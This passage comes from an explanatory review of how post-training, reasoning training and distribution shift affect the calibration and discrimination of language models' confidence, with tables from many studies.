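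Tan and colleagues worked with open-ended questions. They fed each of the tuned model's answers to the base model and used the base model's average token probability as the confidence. The table compares the ECE of this confidence with that of the tuned model's own token probabilities on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Model | TriviaQA, tuned | TriviaQA, base | Natural Questions, tuned | Natural Questions, base |
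|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo 2 (7 billion) | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

Using the base model's probabilities removed most of the error on TriviaQA but a little less than half of it on Natural Questions. Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's. The map worked nearly as well. Its average ECE over five sets of questions and three models was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the base model and 0.370 for the tuned model's own probabilities. They conclude that post-training does not entirely destroy the information needed for calibration, since a map this simple can recover much of it.

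When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature to the Llama model on one set of questions and applied it to another, ECE was on average 0.089 higher than on the original set. This also conflicts with pure sharpening, which would imply that the same temperature works everywhere. Part of the reason may be that the base model's token probabilities were well calibrated on TriviaQA and poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, so the two sets would need different corrections even if post-training had the same effect on both.

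### When discrimination falls

Some results suggest that training on human preferences loses information about which answers are correct. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to Nemotron, a variant that they describe as differing only in RLHF. They measured sampling confidence from 16 answers to each of 200 factual questions. RLHF slightly improved calibration, with the root-mean-square error falling from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. This is only weak evidence of a loss, because with so few questions each AUROC could easily be off by several hundredths, and Llama was not far above chance before RLHF.

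*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer drop. It compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and measured how much 12 sampled answers varied in meaning. The AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.778 and 0.681 on Natural Questions.

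The researchers then spread the 12 samples over six rewordings of each question. This barely changed the base model's scores but raised the chat model's to 0.836 and 0.731, recovering about half of the loss. The chat model's answers depended more on phrasing than the base model's did, so using only one phrasing had missed some of its uncertainty.

Sharpening can produce this pattern even if a model's probabilities still rank its answers correctly. For the answer whose probability rose from 0.7 to 0.93, the chance that all 12 samples would agree on it rose from about 1% to about 40%. Many uncertain answers then receive the same perfect sampling confidence as certain ones, and these ties lower AUROC. A fall in the AUROC of sampling confidence is therefore weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it first appears. But Cox and colleagues recovered only half of the loss, and none of these studies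 shows that the rest can be recovered.

### Does stated confidence fare better?

If preference training distorts token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence as a number might avoid the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration*, an influential 2023 study, found that it did for models trained with RLHF. Tan and colleagues' results mostly agree. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities in 13 of their 15 combinations of model and question set, and its average ECE was 0.287, compared with 0.370 for both token probabilities and P(True). Stated confidence was still far from calibrated, and the base model's probabilities were much better calibrated.

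Post-training also affects the confidence that models state as a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of the four options on MMLU questions, including the wrong ones. The average ECE of the stated percentages was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in chat format. For P(True), it was 0.10 and 0.29. These errors aren't comparable with those for top answers, because most of the options were wrong and a model had to give them low confidence to score well. But they show that the tuned models were far too confident in wrong answers, and that stated percentages were less well calibrated than P(True) in this test.

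Preference training can improve the calibration of one measure of confidence while worsening that of another. In Olmo 2, DPO raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities on TriviaQA from 0.163 to 0.196 but lowered that of stated confidence from 0.300 to 0.227. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, however, RLHF worsened the calibration of stated confidence.

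## What does training models to reason do to calibration?

Unlike the reward in preference training, the reward in reasoning training depends on whether the answer is correct. But the plain RLVR reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%. A model rewarded only for right answers does best by always giving A. After such training, 50 samples would all agree, so sampling confidence would be 1.0, but A would still be right only 60% of the time. If the model had been calibrated before training, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, a single sample would have been right 52% of the time. Training would have raised the accuracy of a single answer by 8 percentage points and sampling confidence in A by 40.

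*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor would consider both and order tests. A model trained to give the single most likely answer tends to repeat one diagnosis, so repeated sampling may never produce the other.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit this effect. By the formula in the previous section, training multiplies the model's odds of giving A over B by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where 0.2 is A's lead over B in expected reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.5, the probability of A would rise from 0.6 to 0.69, and with a weight of 0.1 it would rise to 0.92.

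In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim that without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response, but they prove only that one of the optimal models does. If a question has several correct responses, any mixture of them earns the full reward. The reward therefore pushes the model towards one answer when only one can be right, but not necessarily towards one way of writing it.

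A right-or-wrong reward does nothing to make a model's stated confidence accurate, because the reward is the same whether the model writes "I am 95% sure" or "I am 60% sure" after an answer. Training can still change these numbers as a side effect. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence clustered on a handful of values both before and after reinforcement learning.

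Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from three small reasoning models before training them further. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high on wrong answers too. The developers had already post-trained these models, so the high confidence could have come from any earlier stage of training.

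### Rising confidence during training

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence while training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several responses to each question, scores them, and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. They switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, with eight samples per problem.

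Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a drop in standard deviation from roughly 8 percentage points to 3), so right and wrong answers ended up with very similar confidence. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence by calculating ECE from only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This figure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, less than confidence did, because the model also got more problems right.

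The change is in the direction expected from the incentive, but the experiment covers only one model and one exam of 30 problems. The confidence measure is also unclear. Ma and colleagues define it as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. By that definition, a 500-token solution would need an average token probability of about 0.9997 to score 0.88, which is implausible for sampled text. They may instead have averaged over tokens or used only the final answer.

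### When the outcome is partly chance

A model trained with a better reward can still be miscalibrated if the training algorithm distorts that reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes/no outcomes that depend partly on chance. They used a proper scoring rule as the reward: the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome.

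They began with a toy model that had to forecast yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes", by choosing a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real biological data to predict whether perturbing a given gene, for example by switching it off, would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. They tested it on genes held out of training.

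They compared GRPO with two older algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each response's reward with that prediction. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. They also tested a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

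| Algorithm | ECE, toy data | AUROC, toy data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

AUROC here measures how well the forecasts separate "yes" outcomes from "no" outcomes. On the toy data, standard GRPO pushed every forecast to 0.99 if "yes" was more likely than not, and to 0.01 otherwise. Accuracy hardly differed between the algorithms because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 0.5, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

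A simplified version of Bereket and Leskovec's analysis shows why the division does this. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 0.7 and the model's sampled forecasts all lie close to 0.7. Raise one of them by a small amount $\delta$. Its reward goes up by about $\delta/0.7$ if the outcome is "yes" and down by about $\delta/0.3$ if it is "no". On average the change is

$$0.7 \times \frac{\delta}{0.7} - 0.3 \times \frac{\delta}{0.3} = 0,$$

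so the model has no reason to move away from 0.7.

Now let the forecasts in the group have a standard deviation of $s$. The standard deviation of their rewards is about $s/0.7$ after a "yes" and $s/0.3$ after a "no". Dividing by it turns the gain into $\delta/s$ and the loss into $\delta/s$ as well, and the average becomes

$$0.7 \times \frac{\delta}{s} - 0.3 \times \frac{\delta}{s} = 0.4\,\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

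This is positive, so GRPO raises the forecast even though it was already correct. The logarithm penalized a "no" more than it rewarded a "yes", and the division cancels exactly that difference. Every step then moves the forecast toward the more frequent outcome, until it can go no higher.

Ordinary RLVR has a different cause of overconfidence. Its reward is right-or-wrong, so always giving the likelier answer would earn the most even without the division, and the model would still not be calibrated. Reinforcement learning itself need not cause overconfidence, since PPO and RLOO, which don't distort the reward, both produced well-calibrated forecasts when trained with a proper reward.

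### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence better than other models do, although the incentive alone might not lead one to expect this. The study compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model reasoned step by step, then chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six sets of 1,000 questions, the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

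The most informative results come from two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, on which reasoning did little for accuracy:

| Ordinary → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
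| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models had a lower ECE despite getting fewer questions right, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. AUROC rose in all six comparisons. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model gave more than 80% of its answers one of two confidence levels, centred on 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%.

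In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of reasoning training separately. They compared an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with R1-Distill-Qwen, whose developers fine-tuned it mostly on long chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They also tested Skywork-OR1, which was trained from the distilled model with reinforcement learning on maths. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

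| Questions | Ordinary | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (maths) | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 51.3%, 0.183 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 63.6%, 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 31.2%, 0.446 | 48.1%, 0.352 | 50.4%, 0.298 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 42.7%, 0.472 | 73.3%, 0.152 | 84.7%, 0.074 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 6.8%, 0.624 |
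| FreshQA (facts) | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 36.2%, 0.442 |

On the first four sets, ECE fell at each stage. Much of the first drop came from a steep rise in accuracy. The second drop is harder to attribute to accuracy. On AIME, the reinforcement-learning model got fewer problems right than the distilled one but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC (0.928 compared with 0.813). A model that was always certain would have had an ECE of 0.343 at the distilled model's accuracy and 0.487 at the reinforcement-learning model's. The actual ECEs were 70% and 38% of those figures. On SuperGPQA, the corresponding percentages were 68% and 60%, so the improvement there was small.

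Distillation made ECE worse on the factual questions, and reinforcement learning only reversed that. The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions on SimpleQA and FreshQA together: 76 for the distilled model and 63 for the reinforcement-learning model, against 2,492 for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 4% of the time. Their ECEs on those questions were 0.72 and 0.65, which means they stated confidences of roughly 70% or more.

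The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better. It had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model from the same developer, on all six sets. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.324, compared with 0.515 for V3. But it too declined far fewer questions, 81 compared with V3's 480.

Both studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5 but reached opposite conclusions on factual questions. Question difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that rarely states a confidence below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but not on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time. Yoon and colleagues also made the model assess its confidence explicitly before stating it, which Zeng and colleagues did not do in their main test.

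A smaller comparison also favours reasoning models. On *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions with images, the stated confidence of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 57%, and its ECE was 0.177. For GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, the figures were 97% and 0.482. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, and o3 was the most accurate model tested.

### Overconfident, but compared with what?

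Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. Their ECE was low on older, easier tests and high on SimpleQA and GPQA, because their confidence changed much less from test to test than their accuracy did. Claude was the best calibrated overall.

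Mei and colleagues did not test ordinary models alongside the reasoning ones, so their findings don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. Reasoning models can be overconfident but still less so than the models they replaced.

The two studies differ more on whether longer thinking helps. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude from low to high. On GPQA, more effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where thinking can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, accuracy barely rose and ECE got worse. They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Any model would look overconfident on questions chosen this way, but because accuracy on them is always zero, a rise in ECE means a rise in confidence. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so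 longer thinking made both models more confident in their wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues gave the model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and told it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on thinking. The model read statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports and guessed how much confidence IPCC scientists had assigned to each, from "low" to "very high". Its guesses were on average 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. When the model guessed how strongly the World Health Organization's cancer agency had rated the evidence linking substances to cancer, its average overestimate grew from 15.6% to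 35.6% at 320 tokens.

These figures are only indirect evidence about calibration, because the model was guessing the experts' confidence, not reporting its own. A model could guess "very high" for a statement that the scientists rated "medium" and report that it was only 30% sure of its guess. Accuracy on the climate statements also didn't change steadily with length. It rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% with a short budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

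### Separating the training from the thinking

Training a model to reason changes its weights and also makes it think for longer before it answers. Most of these comparisons change both at once. The experiment on Qwen3-8B isolates the effect of training fairly well, because thinking mode was off throughout, and token-based confidence became worse. Isolating the effect of thinking requires keeping the weights fixed and changing only what the model writes.

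Among other tests, Yoon and colleagues ran Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.207 without thinking and 0.063 with it, but the published thinking-mode scores are identical to those of a different model, QwQ, and may have been copied by mistake. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* compared the two modes at equal accuracy and found that much of the apparent gain from thinking could disappear.

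In a second test, the researchers cut off the chain of thought at eleven points, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as they wrote more, although their accuracy on these factual questions changed little. Ordinary models showed no such trend, and some became less well calibrated.

The third test removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's chain of thought and let the model answer from what was left:

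| What the model saw before answering | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Its full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Reasoning without the passage on its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Reasoning without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Reasoning without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Without any reasoning, the model was slightly worse calibrated than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, whose ECEs were 0.129 and 0.297. The training had therefore not improved the confidence it stated when it answered without reasoning. The part of the text where it considered other answers and changed course mattered most to calibration. This is a little less surprising given that removing the alternatives leaves a one-sided case for the final answer, which gives a reader good reason to be confident.

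Non-reasoning models could get some of the same benefit without training. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's thinking in the prompt, ECE fell for all three models tested. GLM-4's fell most, from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. But forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" when they were about to stop did not reliably help.

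These experiments suggest how a reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence could still improve its calibration. Training teaches the model to explore and check its answers because doing so earns more reward. Any doubts it raises are then already in the text when it states its confidence. This would also explain why more thinking helps only sometimes. Finding a real alternative gives the model a reason to lower its confidence, but if it keeps elaborating its first idea, it adds more text in favour of that idea.

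### Confidence before, during and after the reasoning

If confidence changes as a model reasons, the effect of training may depend on when a researcher measures it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three ways on the same pool of maths problems:

- Supervised tuning used correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model, the teacher.
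- Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward.
- On-policy distillation had the model write its own solutions and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

They measured confidence by how sharply the model's next-token probabilities were concentrated on a few options. This isn't a probability of being right, so they could test only whether it separated success from failure, not whether it was calibrated in the strict sense.

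Before the reasoning, they calculated this measure at the first token and checked whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. During the reasoning, they stopped solutions whose confidence dropped too low and measured the accuracy of the rest. Afterwards, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions. The first and last columns average four maths tests, and the middle column covers the 2024 AIME.

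| Training | Before: AUROC | During: accuracy with all tokens → 30% of tokens | After: all votes → most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | Not reported | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence predicted success worse than chance (AUROC 0.320), because it tended to be higher on problems that the model went on to fail. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, so the confidence still carried information. It may have become a poor guide because the first token mostly reflects how the model usually opens a solution, which reinforcement learning could make more uniform regardless of the problem's difficulty.

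Once the model had committed to an approach, its confidence in right and wrong solutions diverged, and by the end it was the only one of the three trained models whose confidence improved the vote. After on-policy distillation, early confidence was informative, but the model later became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. After supervised tuning, the confidence gap between right and wrong solutions was stable enough to help with early stopping but too small to pick out the best finished solutions.

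Li and colleagues tested one small model only on maths, and two of the four tests have just 30 problems each, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Still, the results for reinforcement learning fit the other experiments. Training can raise a model's confidence overall, as it did for Qwen3-8B, while leaving it more confident in finished answers that are right than in those that are wrong. A system that picks among completed solutions can use that difference, but the same model's confidence would have misled a system that had to decide beforehand whether to attempt a problem or hand it to someone else.

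## Does calibration hold when the inputs change?

A model is calibrated only relative to some population of cases. Suppose a classifier reads scans at a clinic where half the patients have a disease. One finding shows up in 40% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, 200 with the disease and 50 without it have the finding. The classifier gives these 250 patients a 0.8 probability of disease, which is calibrated because 200 of them have the disease.

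A screening programme then uses the same classifier on the general public, of whom only a fifth have the disease. Among 1,000 people, 80 of the 200 with the disease have the finding, and so do 80 of the 800 without it. A person with the finding now has a 0.5 probability of having the disease, but the classifier still outputs 0.8.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If the share of positive cases changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a calibrated probability $p$ should become $p'$, where

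$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In the example, the last factor is one quarter, so odds of 4 to 1 become even odds, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.83, and 0.5 becomes 0.2. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because, with two options, it leaves 0.5 unchanged.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. The last column of the table describes an ideal forecaster that knew the true probability for every input in the old population.

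| What changes | What stays the same | Example | Effect on the ideal forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | The chance of each outcome, given the input | The patients are older, and the model sees their age | None |
| Outcome rates (label shift) | How common each input is among positive and among negative cases | The disease is rarer | Its probabilities become wrong |
| The relation between input and outcome (concept shift) | Possibly nothing | A new, harmless condition causes the same finding | Its probabilities become wrong |

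New inputs alone don't show which kind of shift has happened. At the original clinic, the chance of disease was 80% for patients with the finding and 40% for those without it. In the screening programme, 16% of people have the finding. If those chances still hold, the share with the disease is 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.4, or about 46%. If instead the finding is as common as before among the sick and among the healthy, the share is 20%. Both possibilities fit the scans, so telling them apart requires some confirmed diagnoses. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) makes this choice explicit by offering two ways to estimate outcome rates in new data, each with different assumptions about what has stayed stable.

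### What a guarantee requires

No model can be calibrated under every possible shift. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that the best predictor changes when the relation between input and outcome changes, so no single predictor is best under every shift.

A calibrated model that doesn't give each input its true probability can become miscalibrated when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance of disease for every patient, but 90% of younger patients and 70% of older patients have the disease. With equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated. If nine in ten new patients are older, only 72% of the new patients have the disease.

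The model would have avoided this error if it had been calibrated for each age group separately. Multicalibration extends that requirement to many overlapping groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination, and proved that for any collection of large groups there is an approximately multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the groups' descriptions.

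In the more general version, each group is a function $h$ that gives every input a weight. A predictor $f$ of a yes/no outcome $Y$ is multicalibrated if, for every $h$ in a chosen family and every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - v)\,h(X) \mid f(X) = v\bigr] = 0.$$

The link to distribution shift is that a change in inputs is itself a reweighting. Let $w(x)$ be how common input $x$ is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. Then

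$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[Y - v \mid f(X) = v\bigr] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[(Y - v)\,w(X) \mid f(X) = v\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(X) \mid f(X) = v\bigr]}.$$

If $w$ belongs to the family, the numerator is zero and the model is still calibrated. This takes three conditions:

- The relation between input and outcome stays the same.
- Every kind of input in the new population also occurred in the old one, since otherwise $w$ is undefined.
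- The family of groups contains $w$ or something close to it.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use the same idea to show that a single predictor trained on one source population can estimate the average outcome in many new populations about as well as the standard method, which fits a separate reweighting for each. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to the new population.

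Changes in outcome rates are harder to handle, because the weights then depend on the outcome as well as the input. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to groups defined by both, but the more such groups there are, the fewer predictors can be calibrated for all of them. In the screening example no predictor could, because a prediction of 0.8 would have to match an outcome rate of 80% at the clinic and 50% in the screening programme. Giving the model an input that reveals the setting, such as whether the patient came from the clinic or from screening, resolves the conflict.

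Multicalibration also protects small groups less. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to language models, and its definition allows each group a squared calibration error of up to a fixed tolerance divided by the group's share of the data. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a group that makes up half the data can be off by about 0.014, and one that makes up a thousandth of it by about 0.32. As an earlier section described, a large network that minimises log loss should end up roughly multicalibrated on groups that a small network can pick out. This is a theoretical reason to expect broad pretraining to help under shift, but the guarantee is weak for subjects and languages that are rare in the training text.

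### Early tests on images and text

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs, then tested them on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased. The table shows ECE on the corrupted versions of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

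| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean or lightly corrupted images but not on heavily corrupted ones. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where the researchers randomly scrambled some of the inputs, it did worse than no correction. Averaging the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points gave the best calibration under these changes. Doubling the width of a single network brought no such benefit under medium or heavy corruption, so size doesn't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that the networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar images, which makes their average appropriately less confident there.

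The text experiment used new topics instead of corruption. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts from ten others. None of the topics it could choose was right for these posts, so they measured how widely the network spread its probabilities. Only the averaged networks were consistently less certain on the unfamiliar topics.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested whether pretraining on a large body of text helps models stay calibrated on new data. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, with 110 million parameters each, on three tasks and tested them on data from different sources. For comparison, the table includes ESIM, an older network without such pretraining. Each cell gives ECE on familiar data, then on new data.

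| Task | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.013 → 0.128 | 0.025 → 0.070 | 0.019 → 0.036 |
| Do two texts mean the same? (Quora, then Twitter) | 0.037 → 0.084 | 0.027 → 0.085 | 0.023 → 0.096 |
| Which continuation is most plausible? | 0.070 → 0.196 | 0.025 → 0.126 | 0.018 → 0.119 |

Pretraining reduced the loss of calibration on the first and third tasks, though ECE still rose on both. On the second, RoBERTa was slightly worse calibrated than ESIM after the shift. The third task's new questions were written to make pretrained models fail, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% to 42%. The best temperature was 1.10 on the familiar questions and 2.77 on the new ones, so using the first temperature on the new questions barely helped, cutting ECE from 0.119 to 0.112.

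Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct option only 90% of the probability, worked much better on the new questions, where RoBERTa's ECE was 0.021. But it worsened calibration on the familiar questions, where the ECE was 0.088.

### Knowing what it knows on a new task

Those studies tested confidence in a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that were correct. They then tested this output on tasks it had not been trained on.

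The table gives results for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. AUROC here measures how well the predictions separate questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
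| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic results are the clearest evidence that discrimination can carry over to new inputs even when calibration doesn't. After training only on trivia, the model separated easy sums from hard ones very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as when the training set included arithmetic. On the last-word task, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5.

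Most of the miscalibration on new tasks was underconfidence, so unfamiliar material doesn't always make a model overconfident. Training on more tasks improved calibration on the school maths problems, which were in neither training set, but changed the error from underconfidence to overconfidence. AUROC and calibration on new tasks both generally improved with model size.

### Other languages

Translating a question changes the input but not the right answer, so it is a fairly clean way to test whether current language models stay calibrated when inputs change. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions, in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer. In the African languages, accuracy was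 half that in English, ECE was 0.19 higher, and AUROC was 0.60 compared with 0.82.

The difference in accuracy complicates this result, as it did the comparisons between large and small models. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, the AUROC gap almost disappeared and ECE was 0.09 lower in the African languages. The models answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly. But when Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, measured by how often other models missed them, 54% to 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on the method. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models are worse at judging their own answers in these languages or the questions are simply harder for them.

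To keep its error rate on African-language questions no higher than in English, a model that answers only the questions it is most confident about could answer just 7.6% of the full set. It could answer 51% if its confidence ranked its answers perfectly. Refitting confidence separately for each language, using known answers in that language, cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. The share of questions the model could answer stayed the same, because refitting didn't change how its confidence ranked its answers.

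Stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages stated confidence was worse, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43 for token probabilities.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a milder effect for stronger models and a different language. Translating its questions into Marathi changed calibration and discrimination only modestly, and barely affected GPT-5.4's calibration. This fits the view that a capable enough model responds to a translated question as it would to the original. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would do as well in Ewe or Wolof, which have far less text to train on.

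### Other wordings

Rewording a prompt is a much smaller change than switching languages, and it has little effect on most confidence measures. When Xia and colleagues reworded the instructions given to eleven models, most of the ten measures they tested barely changed in cases where the answer kept its meaning. They did not test sampling confidence, which Matta and colleagues found does shift when the question is reworded.

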